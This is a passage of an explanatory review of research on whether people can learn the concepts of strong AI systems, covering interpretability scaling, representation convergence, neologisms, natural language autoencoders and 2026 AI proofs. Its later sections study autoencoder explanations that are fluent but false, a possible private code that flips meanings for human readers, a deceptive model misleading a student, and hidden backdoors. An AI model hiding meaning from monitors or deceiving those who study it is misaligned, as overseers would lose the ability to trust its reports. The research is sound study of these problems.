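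The retinal classifier is an exception to the pattern. Despite ophthalmology's rich vocabulary, trained people reached only 0.66 at predicting sex, against the Google network's 0.97. The computer's measurement of the tumour-adipose feature also scored about 0.66 at predicting survival, but it looks like a much better explanation mainly because the survival model itself reached only 0.70. The tasks differ, so the matching scores are a coincidence, but the comparison shows that a simple cue can account for most of a weak model's performance and much less of a strong model's. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain systems that far surpass people.

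Published successes are not a random sample either, because researchers who cannot explain a model often have nothing to publish.

The effect of expert effort is easier to see. Wulczyn and colleagues sorted tissue into 200 groups. Pathologists described ten of these, and two further studies between 2023 and 2024 examined one of those ten in detail. Experts could not give this much attention to every concept in a general system.

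On the other hand, experts may be needed only at the start. People with no training in pathology recognised the tumour-adipose feature at least as well as pathologists did, and in the retinal study of Delavari and colleagues, beginners learned as much as ophthalmologists. In both cases, specialists worked out a good description that other people could then learn quickly. If that holds more widely, the amount of expert effort needed depends much more on how many concepts need explaining than on how many people need to learn them.

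A fairly simple experiment could measure the value of vocabulary. Researchers could show two groups of beginners the same tissue images and tell both groups which images contain the tumour-adipose feature, but tell only one group that the feature consists of tumour cells next to fat. The difference between the groups' scores on new images would show how much the words had helped. Repeating the experiment with concepts that are harder to describe would show whether examples can make up for missing words, as they may have done for the grandmasters.

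## Whether broader and stronger models have more human-like concepts

The models that researchers have partly explained each covered one field, whereas superhuman systems would be broader and much stronger. If the narrow-task argument is correct and training on many tasks rules out strange concepts, a broader system's concepts should be easier to recognise. Greater strength could make them easier or harder to recognise.

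### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who then led an OpenAI team that studied the inside of neural networks, made an early guess about how a model's strength relates to how easily people can interpret it. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger describes the curve Olah used to show this relationship.

The curve starts high with models as simple as linear regression, where anyone can read off how much each input counts. It falls for somewhat stronger models, which lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and learn confused ones instead. It then rises until about human level, as models gain the capacity for clearer concepts, and falls again as their concepts become "still crisp but now quite alien". Hubinger suspected that this last fall depends on the interpreter being an unaided human, and that people with strong AI assistance might avoid it.

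A superhuman general system belongs on the last slope. The retinal network is harder to place. It can do only a few things, which would make it a weak model with a confused cue and put it in the valley, but it far outperforms people at predicting sex from a retina, which would put it on the last slope. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any single scale of intelligence depends on arbitrary weights for different tasks, and that an equally plausible scale would give a very different result. If the retinal network is in the valley, it could be just as hard to interpret as a superhuman system, but because it is too weak rather than too strong, and experience with one would be a poor guide to the other.

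Olah later asked people not to take the curve too seriously. Commenting on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he explained that he had made it for a talk in about 2017 to illustrate a vague intuition. His impression was that, among models that read handwritten digits, one with no hidden layer is easy to understand, one with a single hidden layer is very hard, and large convolutional ones are perhaps slightly easier. He found AlexNet, a photograph classifier from 2012, noticeably easier, and InceptionV1, from 2014, easier still. These examples cover the valley and the climb out of it, but not the final descent.

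Olah also offered other explanations for the climb. Small models may overfit, memorising quirks of their training images, and larger photograph collections may reduce this. The later models may also have less superposition, where a network stores more features than it has neurons, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Or the pattern may be peculiar to vision. He suspected a mixture. If superposition is the main cause, the hard models may have had clear concepts all along, and a sparse autoencoder could recover them without the models becoming stronger.

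Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted the curve because one-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones. Tiny image models, by contrast, are very hard to interpret. The post's author wondered whether today's large language models are still in the valley. They may be, but the curve is difficult to refute if any hard-to-interpret model can be said to be in the valley.

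One commenter suggested measuring the total amount of a model's ability that people can explain, rather than the share. People may understand nearly everything a tiny language model does, but it does very little. As models improve, the amount people understand could grow even as the share shrinks. A forecast could then be pessimistic about the share of concepts people will understand but optimistic about the number.

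The curve also combines three questions that can have different answers: whether strong models' concepts resemble one another's, whether those concepts resemble people's, and whether people can learn the ones that don't, as engineers learned entropy.

### Testing whether larger models are easier to interpret

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether scaling up vision models makes their units easier for people to understand. They showed people images that strongly activate one unit of a network, alongside images that barely activate it. The participants then picked which of two new images would activate the unit strongly. The team collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models.

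With photographs as examples, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on between about a million and 400 million images. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the last model on Olah's list. People's scores fell sharply for all the models when the new images differed less in how strongly they activated the unit.

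The team had expected that models whose classifications resemble people's might also have more understandable units, but the units of these models were no easier to understand. A model can therefore classify pictures much as people do while using features that people find no easier to predict than other models' features.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in this test. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, they repeated it for two of the models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images that gave almost no information about the unit. People should have dropped to 50 percent, but they scored 60 percent for one model and 53.6 percent for the other, presumably by working out what the unit did not respond to. When scores are measured from these baselines, the two models swap places in the ranking.

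Colin and colleagues then designed a test without this shortcut. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision models, showed people examples of what activates each feature, and asked them to click where the feature would respond in a new image. Other participants described features in their own words. The analysis covered about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

Two of the models had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which learn from broad data and serve as a base for many tasks. On a scale where 50 is chance, people scored 86 for the larger labelled-image model and between 71 and 80 for the four foundation models, which were about the same size. People's descriptions of the foundation models' features also agreed less with each other. This is the opposite of what we would expect if broad training reliably made concepts more human-like.

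The comparison may favour the models trained on labels. The researchers picked features that mattered for sorting images into ImageNet's human-defined categories, and training on labels encourages features that follow such categories. Still, a model's performance on other tasks did not predict how interpretable its features were, although six models is a small sample for detecting a correlation.

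Scores were higher, however, for features that respond to a small part of an image, and for models that group things into broad categories much as people do. Agreement with people's finer judgments of similarity made no difference. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored 79.6, against 71 for its predecessor DINOv2. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they predicted those features worst.

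Other results from 2026 also suggest that design matters more than size. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compares eleven vision models on three datasets, using five explanation methods, and reports no consistent benefit from scale. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that models built to be interpretable improve on all four of its measures of interpretability with more computing power, up to a model with 8 billion parameters. These models had to represent things in terms humans can understand, so the result does not show what ordinary training would produce.

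### Do strong models agree with each other?

Even if strong models' concepts are unfamiliar, it would help if the models shared them, because people might then need to learn each concept only once. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's comparison of ordinary experience to watching shadows on the wall of a cave. On this view, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and better models recover more of that world from them.

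To compare two models, researchers give both the same items and check whether the models treat the same ones as similar. Each model turns an item into a long list of numbers, called its representation. Suppose the items are 1,024 pictures with captions, and one shows a lighthouse. Researchers find the ten other pictures whose representations in a vision model are closest to the lighthouse picture's, and the ten other captions whose representations in a language model are closest to the lighthouse caption's. If two of those ten captions belong to pictures among the ten, the lighthouse item scores 0.2. The models' score is the average over all items. Unrelated models would score 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

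Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model is at predicting text, the more closely it matches vision models in which items it represents as similar, even though it was not trained on images. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones also had representations more like each other's. Huh and colleagues suggest that the demands of many tasks are one cause. They also suggest that larger models can get closer to the best representation, if there is one, and that networks tend to find simple solutions, which leaves fewer solutions for them to reach.

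The highest score between language and vision models was 0.16, so the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement. They also restrict their argument to systems trained for many tasks, so it would not cover the retinal network. They accept that a narrow system, such as one that predicts protein structures, may do best with shortcuts.

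Huh and colleagues also report that language models arrange colours much as people perceive them, and that larger models do so more closely. But people already understand colour. Huh and colleagues also warn that researchers often try to make AI systems resemble people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Neighbours and distances

Early studies overstated convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which size alone raises similarity scores. Larger models tend to represent each item with a longer list of numbers, which produces more accidental similarity on measures that compare all the items at once. They also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Going from ten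 layers in each model to 40 raises the number of chances for a lucky match from 100 to 1,600.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and repeat the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They take the score t that only 5 percent of these comparisons exceed, and rescale the real score s so that chance counts as zero:

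calibrated score = (s − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if s is below t

For example, a score of 0.60 sounds high, but if shuffled captions can reach 0.50, the calibrated score is only 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and vision models. On a common global measure, which compares the whole pattern of similarities, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. On the measure of shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. So better models do increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but much of their apparent agreement on the overall arrangement came from model size. They call the narrower claim, that models converge on which items are close, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

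You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this distinction between local and global measures is the wrong one. The local measure depends only on which items are neighbours, while the global ones also depend on how far apart the items are. They therefore devised a global measure that does not require distances to match. For each model, they connect all the items with the shortest possible network of links, then count the links the two networks share. After the same calibration, better models still agreed more on this measure. Requiring the distances to match weakened the trend both locally and globally.

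How strict that requirement is matters. You and colleagues weight each shared link by

w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and τ sets the tolerance. At τ = 1, a link that is twice as long in one model counts for half. At τ = 0.01, which they call moderate, a link only 1 percent longer counts for just 0.37. Models could fail that test and still have much the same view of what resembles what.

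Knowing which things a model treats as alike is useful for translation because it would let a teacher choose examples that belong together, much as the grandmasters learned from puzzles on a shared theme. But agreement between models does not show that they have found anything real. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structures could rest on a spurious correlation. If most photographs of cows also show grass, many models may place cows near meadows, and their agreement will reflect how people take photographs.

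### Models of molecules and galaxies

Scientific models are closer to the predictors that researchers have tried to explain. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some take the positions of atoms as input, and others take a molecule written as a string of letters. As models got better at predicting the energy of a material, their representations came closer to those of the best model.

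The study also included language models trained on general text. When given molecules as strings, these models formed representations that strongly resembled those of models trained on chemical strings. This gives some support to comparing general systems with narrow ones.

But when given large molecules unlike those in their training data, nearly all the models fell back on much the same poor representation, which left out information needed to predict the energy. Models can therefore resemble each other because they all miss the same information. If people learned a concept from such a group of models, the agreement would give them false confidence in it.

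Astronomers can independently check what models share, because they have measured many properties of the same galaxies. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) gave galaxy images to eleven families of models, most of them trained on everyday photographs or text. Larger models encoded more about a galaxy's mass, star formation rate and redshift (the stretching of its light, which indicates distance). A model trained on galaxy images did not stand out from the general ones.

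Models that encoded these quantities better also shared more neighbours. In 21 pairs of models, Borrell and colleagues removed the directions in the models' activity that corresponded to the three quantities. Agreement fell in every pair, but removing random directions did not lower it. So the models agree partly because they encode quantities that astronomers already have words for.

It is less clear how large that part is. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) studied 36 models and found shared neighbours in all 139 comparisons analysed. When they statistically removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, most of the agreement remained. The remaining agreement may come from other familiar properties, such as a galaxy's shape, or from something astronomers have not named. Larger models did not agree more, whereas they did in the tests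 by Borrell and colleagues.

Duraphe and colleagues then tried to use the agreement. They fitted a simple formula that predicts redshift from a model's activity when it processes images from one telescope. The formula explained about half the variation in redshift on images from that telescope. When they applied it unchanged to the model's activity for the same galaxies seen by another telescope, it did worse in every case than guessing the average redshift, even though the two sets of representations shared neighbours.

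This was a strict test, because it made no adjustment between the telescopes, and even a simple one might have helped. Still, it shows that two representations can place the same objects near each other but encode a property along different directions, so shared neighbours don't guarantee a shared concept that people could learn once and apply everywhere.

The models still differ in what they capture. Smith and Sourav (2026), in *Gestalt*, combined the representations of 22 models into one, which beat every individual model on 19 of 21 measures of galaxies' properties and shapes. If the models had converged on the same representation, combining them should have added little. Some of the gain may come from averaging out noise, but the gain was larger when the models had more varied designs.

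### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A model can also predict almost perfectly without having the concept a scientist would use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. The network predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

To see whether it had learned Newton's laws, they trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. A model that already represented positions, masses and velocities properly should need few examples to learn the force. This one did poorly. The researchers then searched for the formula that best matched its answers. Newton's law is

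F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems the search instead returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not involve distance at all. Each of the five samples gave a different formula, none of them close to Newton's. A model given the true positions, masses and velocities led the same search to the correct law.

Vafa and colleagues also studied networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the position wrong, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The network had kept what it needed to predict the next move but lost other details of the board.

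These results fit the narrow-task argument. Anyone who tried to translate the orbit network's representation of gravity would have found a collection of rules that work in some places and not in others, even though people understand the law behind the orbits well.

However, a narrow task does not necessarily lead to this outcome. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were next to each other. It never fully learned this, so a circular orbit became four blurred clouds in its internal map. Without a good map, it could not work out the distances it needed to work out gravity.

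Liu and colleagues gave the network continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Johannes Kepler did. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces, as Newton did. Predicting the next position with Newton's laws takes only the current and previous ones, whereas fitting an ellipse takes a longer stretch of the orbit.

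The task stayed as narrow as before, but a few design choices determined whether the network learned nonsense, Kepler's geometry or Newton's forces. Liu and colleagues consider these choices general, with little physics built in. But they knew which law they hoped to find. Scientists studying something they don't yet understand would have no such guide for choosing between designs, or for telling a confused concept from an alien one.

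### Above human level

Nearly all this evidence concerns things that people already understand, such as everyday objects, colours and orbits. Some of the models outperform any unaided person. For example, nobody can estimate a crystal's energy by looking at a list of atomic positions. But the materials models learned from energies that physicists had calculated with quantum theory, so their success does not require a concept beyond that theory. None of these studies tested whether people could learn what the strongest models share.

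AlphaZero is still the clearest superhuman case, and grandmasters could partly learn its concepts. But AlphaZero is narrow, so we cannot infer from it where a general system would lie on Olah's curve.

Researchers could test the final descent more directly. They could take a series of general models, from well below human level in some field to well above it, and find features that the strongest ones share and the weaker ones lack. They could then teach those features to specialists and use Kim and colleagues' prediction test, with the same amount of teaching for each. If Olah's intuition is right, scores should rise as models get stronger, then start to fall at some point after the models surpass the specialists. If scores stayed flat, the unfamiliar concepts of stronger models would be no harder to learn than those of weaker ones, at least among the features researchers had found.

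## Whether a general system can explain its own concepts

In an experiment like that, researchers would have to find the features and teach them. A general system might do both itself, which is the largest advantage anyone claims for general systems over narrow predictors. Researchers have begun to test this by asking models to explain themselves and by training other models to describe the first models' internal activity.

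### A model that teaches

Kim and colleagues, who devised the prediction test, call their broader proposal "agentic interpretability". A method qualifies if the model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it over several turns of conversation, using an estimate of what that person knows and finds confusing. The person should understand the model better afterward. Probes and sparse autoencoders don't qualify, because researchers use them to inspect a model without its help.

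Their main example for superhuman knowledge extends the AlphaZero study, in which grandmasters learned from lines of moves without explanation. A version of AlphaZero built on a language model could talk to the player instead. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, introduce a concept under a made-up name such as "super_chess_37", set puzzles on it and answer questions. The puzzles would be slightly too hard for the player to solve alone but manageable with guidance, a range the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development. This is close to Michie's "ultra-strong" learning, which requires the program to teach.

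The example is hypothetical, and Kim and colleagues list several limits of the method. It depends on a cooperative model because a deceptive one could mislead its student, so they recommend inspection for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest questioning a model while altering its internal activity, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery, because a false story would then have to fit what the researchers see. Conversation is also an inefficient way to get a complete account of a model.

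Evaluation is also difficult because the learner's replies shape the lesson. No two people get the same one, so researchers would struggle to reproduce a result or isolate its cause. This problem looks manageable, since human tutors also adapt to their students and researchers can still compare the average results of tutored and untutored groups. Kim and colleagues also raise the harder problem of checking a lesson whose content no person can verify.

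### Coining words for machine concepts

The made-up name in the chess example comes from an earlier proposal by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025). In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, they argue that people need new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts. They accept that any concept may have a long description in ordinary words. But if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, they would find it hard to talk about houses, and harder still to talk about related concepts such as houseboats.

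A new word also discourages researchers from assuming that a concept is familiar. OpenAI used the name "sentiment neuron" for a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather call the concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. They concede that having a word for a concept isn't the same as understanding it.

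To make such a word, researchers use the way a language model reads. The model first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, its embedding. The researchers add a new token w, usually start it with the embedding of an unrelated word, and use it in prompts such as "Give me a w answer". Each prompt x comes with one response that shows the concept, y⁺, and one that does not, y⁻. Training then looks for the embedding E_w that solves:

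minimise over E_w the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

The loss L falls as the model becomes more likely to produce y⁺ and less likely to produce y⁻. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before on prompts without the new word.

Hewitt and colleagues used this method to make a word for a machine's idea of a good answer. They had Gemma, a small open model from Google, write several responses to each instruction and score them, then took the highest-scoring response as y⁺ and the lowest as y⁻. When they asked for "extremely good" answers with the new word in place of "good", Gemma scored the answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" answers. A request for an extremely good tiramisu recipe produced a gushing one, and the opposite request produced a refusal to provide unsafe recipes. A person can learn from this that Gemma gives refusals low scores,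 which is a real but small discovery about a machine concept.

### Asking the model what the word means

In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the model to define the new words. They trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma on seven simple concepts, such as short answers and flattery, using 2,100 examples for each. They then asked it for synonyms of each word and asked twelve questions about what such answers are like. A stronger model, Gemini, condensed the replies into a single definition. Gemma had learned the words only from examples, but it could often describe the concepts. For instance, it wrote that "wrong answer" responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

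To check a definition, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the model still behaved the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the distance from the model's normal behaviour to the training examples:

score = (result − normal) / (training examples − normal)

Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. A score of 98 percent therefore means answers of about two sentences.

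| Concept | New word | Full definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the definitions worked almost as well as the words. But plug-in evaluation tests whether a definition works on a model, so a definition can pass without meaning much to a person. In an early trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produces single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to four. English speakers don't use "lack" to mean "brief", so Hewitt and colleagues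 call it a machine-only synonym.

The highest score in the table is misleading for a similar reason. The definition of "wrong answer" was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters, or to refuse to engage. Following it produces answers even worse than the training examples, so the score exceeds 100 percent. But a student who learned this definition would expect gibberish, and would probably fail to recognise a fluent, confident mistake as a wrong answer.

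All seven concepts came from people, so the researchers knew what a correct definition would look like. They also trained a word for responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer, a concept much closer to a machine's own. Gemma produced such responses 67 percent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 percent when the prompt contained five examples instead. The word evidently captures something about which responses Gemini favors, but people can't determine from this result what it is.

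### Turning internal activity into text

Asking a model to explain itself works only if its answers reflect what happens inside it. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist reported that models' written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide. Another approach is to translate the model's internal activity directly.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to do this that they developed at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They take the activation h, the list of numbers at one layer of a model as it processes one token. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the original numbers, producing ĥ. Training rewards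 the pair for making ĥ close to h. The researchers measure how much survives the round trip as:

share of variance recovered = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so always guessing the average would score 0 and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Both copies were first trained separately on Claude's summaries of the text the model was processing, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Training them together then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. English text can therefore carry most of the variation in a model's activations at that layer, with a fifth to two-fifths lost.

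The explanations have helped people make discoveries. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had classed the user as a Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data where somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

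These autoencoders can also reveal information that a model encodes but cannot report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. They phrased each question in 32 ways. For nearly every phrasing, Qwen did better when it read descriptions of its own activity than when it read the document. Asking a model, at least a small one, is therefore a poor way to find out everything it encodes. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the documents alone, so a stronger system may need such descriptions less. The questions also covered only properties that people already have words for.

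### How much activity a model can put into words

A round trip through text shows how much of an activation somebody can rebuild from a description. It doesn't show which part the model itself could talk about. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for that part with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the activity at one position t would change the final layer at that position and every later one, t′, and average the result over a thousand texts:

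J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's normal last step for choosing a word gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

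Each word in the model's vocabulary has such a pattern, and combinations of a small number of them (usually no more than 25) make up what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activity. Even for a single concept, it held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in the model's representation. Yet the model's reports depended mostly on that small part. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They then swapped part of the concept's representation for the same part of another sport's. The new sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials when they swapped the J-space part, and in 5 percent when they swapped everything else.

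The figures don't show that more than 90 percent of what a model represents is impossible to put into words, because they measure variance rather than the number of concepts. The features outside the J-space mostly concern grammar and bookkeeping, which people may not need to translate. The lens also covers only words that form a single token, so it can miss concepts that take a phrase to express.

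Some information also moves into the J-space when a question requires it. In one test, Claude continued a passage whose lines were roughly equal in width. It broke its own lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers instead asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there and Claude answered correctly. A model can therefore use a quantity that isn't yet in a form it can report, and then report it when asked. This is encouraging for agentic interpretability, but line length already has a name. If a concept has no word, the lens has no specific pattern for it and can at best show words for related things.

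The figures of 60 to 80 percent and less than 10 percent measure different things. An autoencoder's text can run to nearly 500 tokens, and its reconstructor can recover a lot of grammar and context from a quoted phrase. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an autoencoder for a small Qwen model recovered 0.70 of the variance after normal training, while one that started from descriptions of only the most recent token recovered 0.67. Much of the recovered information may therefore concern the latest word or two, and little of it may be what we would call a concept.

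### Fluent explanations that are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations often contain false claims. Given a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty, one explanation named a historical source that the text never mentions. According to *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64 percent of the claims that Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28 percent of those about named people and things and 24 percent of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the explanations for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur from token to token. People can check claims about a text by reading it, but they have no such check for claims about what the model is thinking.

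The post also reports training an autoencoder that started from deliberately false descriptions. After training, it recovered 0.68 of the variance, almost as much as the normal one, but 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. The false descriptions usually quoted the last word correctly, which may have been enough for the reconstructor. The model was small, and even the normal autoencoder made plausible claims only 7.6 percent of the time, far less often than Anthropic's. Still, the experiment shows that a good reconstruction is very weak evidence that the text is true.

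Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this follows from the way these systems learn. The reconstructor needs only enough information to pick out the right activation, and a text can supply that without describing what the activation does, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. Editing an explanation and watching the model's behaviour change is better evidence, but it can fail to settle what the activation means. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 that it would earn a reward for even numbers, then asked for an odd one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and altered the model's activity to match, it gave more odd numbers. They took this as evidence that the explanation had captured a belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit would have the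 same effect on a stored instruction or a mere tendency towards certain outputs.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measures how well a reader can use the explanations to tell true from false. On its scale, 0 is the score a reader gets from shuffled evidence and 100 is perfect. On the task of identifying which conversation an explanation came from, readers scored between 58 and 74 for a Qwen model. The harder task was to choose between a true account of a conversation and versions with one or two altered claims. A language model that read the explanations scored 12 on this task for Qwen and about 25 for a larger Gemma model. When it read the conversation itself, it scored between 92 and 100.

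That is a serious weakness for teaching, because a student learning a concept mainly has to rule out things that almost fit it. The explanations also never mentioned a hint in the prompt, even though a simple probe could detect from the activity whether the hint had caused the model's answer.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a short final stage of training that rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. Accuracy rose considerably with little loss elsewhere. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the output became vague and full of hedges. Either way, the reward covers only claims that somebody can check.

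### Text that means something else to the machine

An explanation that looks accurate could still carry a private code between the verbaliser and the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the two models were probably not relying much on odd wording or word order.

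Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can completely rule out a private code. Suppose the verbaliser always swaps the words "reward" and "penalty", and the reconstructor swaps them back. The score stays the same, but a person reading the text gets every claim about rewards or penalties backwards. Paraphrasing the text might not reveal the swap, because replacing "penalty" with "punishment" keeps the error.

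Denamganaï also tested for private conventions between the verbaliser and its reconstructor by giving the explanations to a new reconstructor that had not trained with the verbaliser. For Qwen, the new reconstructor did as well as the original. For Gemma, the original did better on some tests, which suggests that the pair had developed private conventions. These conventions do not explain why readers struggled to tell true accounts from false ones, since readers struggled with both models.

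The machine-only synonyms show that models can share a code without being trained together. For example, "lack" meant something like "brief" to two different models. So even if a second model rates an explanation as correct, people can't be sure that the explanation means what it appears to mean.

### True descriptions without a human concept

People may lack the concept behind an explanation even when the explanation is true and written in plain English, as with the xeno-representations of Pierucci and colleagues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a model may be unable to put some of the information it contains into words. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, which the model may be unable to name even when other tools can detect it.

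An autoencoder also describes one activation at a time, but a concept covers many cases, so somebody has to read explanations of many activations and work out what they share. If an accurate summary is too long to learn, researchers could still train a new word for the concept and use it in prompts, which would let them control the model with a concept they did not understand.

### Whether anyone has learned a superhuman concept this way

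None of these works reports an experiment in which people learned an initially superhuman concept that came from a general system. Kim and colleagues' chess lesson is hypothetical. Plug-in evaluation tests definitions on models rather than people. People have mostly used autoencoders and the Jacobian lens to learn facts about models that can be stated in familiar terms, such as that a model had faulty training data.

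The nearest precedent is the four grandmasters' study of AlphaZero's ideas, but AlphaZero plays only board games and could not explain anything to them. The word for responses to which Gemini assigns high probability did come from a general system, and it captures a preference that nobody had put into words. But predicting which text Gemini prefers is not obviously a superhuman skill worth learning, and the experiment tested how well the word worked on Gemma, another language model. The AI proofs of 2026 show that superhuman results are no longer scarce, so researchers who want to run the missing experiment have material for it.

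## What the AI proofs of 2026 show about understanding superhuman results

In late 2026, general AI systems proved or helped to prove several theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These proofs therefore offer some direct evidence about whether people can understand superhuman work. They vary enormously in how hard they are to read. One is 17 million lines of code, and another is a five-page paper.

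### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can differ from the standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x is at most √x · ln(x) / (8π) for every x above about 2,700. At a million, that is about 550. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that assume it.

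On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and a more general version of it, which he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. By that evening, Sutherland (2026) had reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that several independently written checkers accepted them.

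The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted for Mathlib. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

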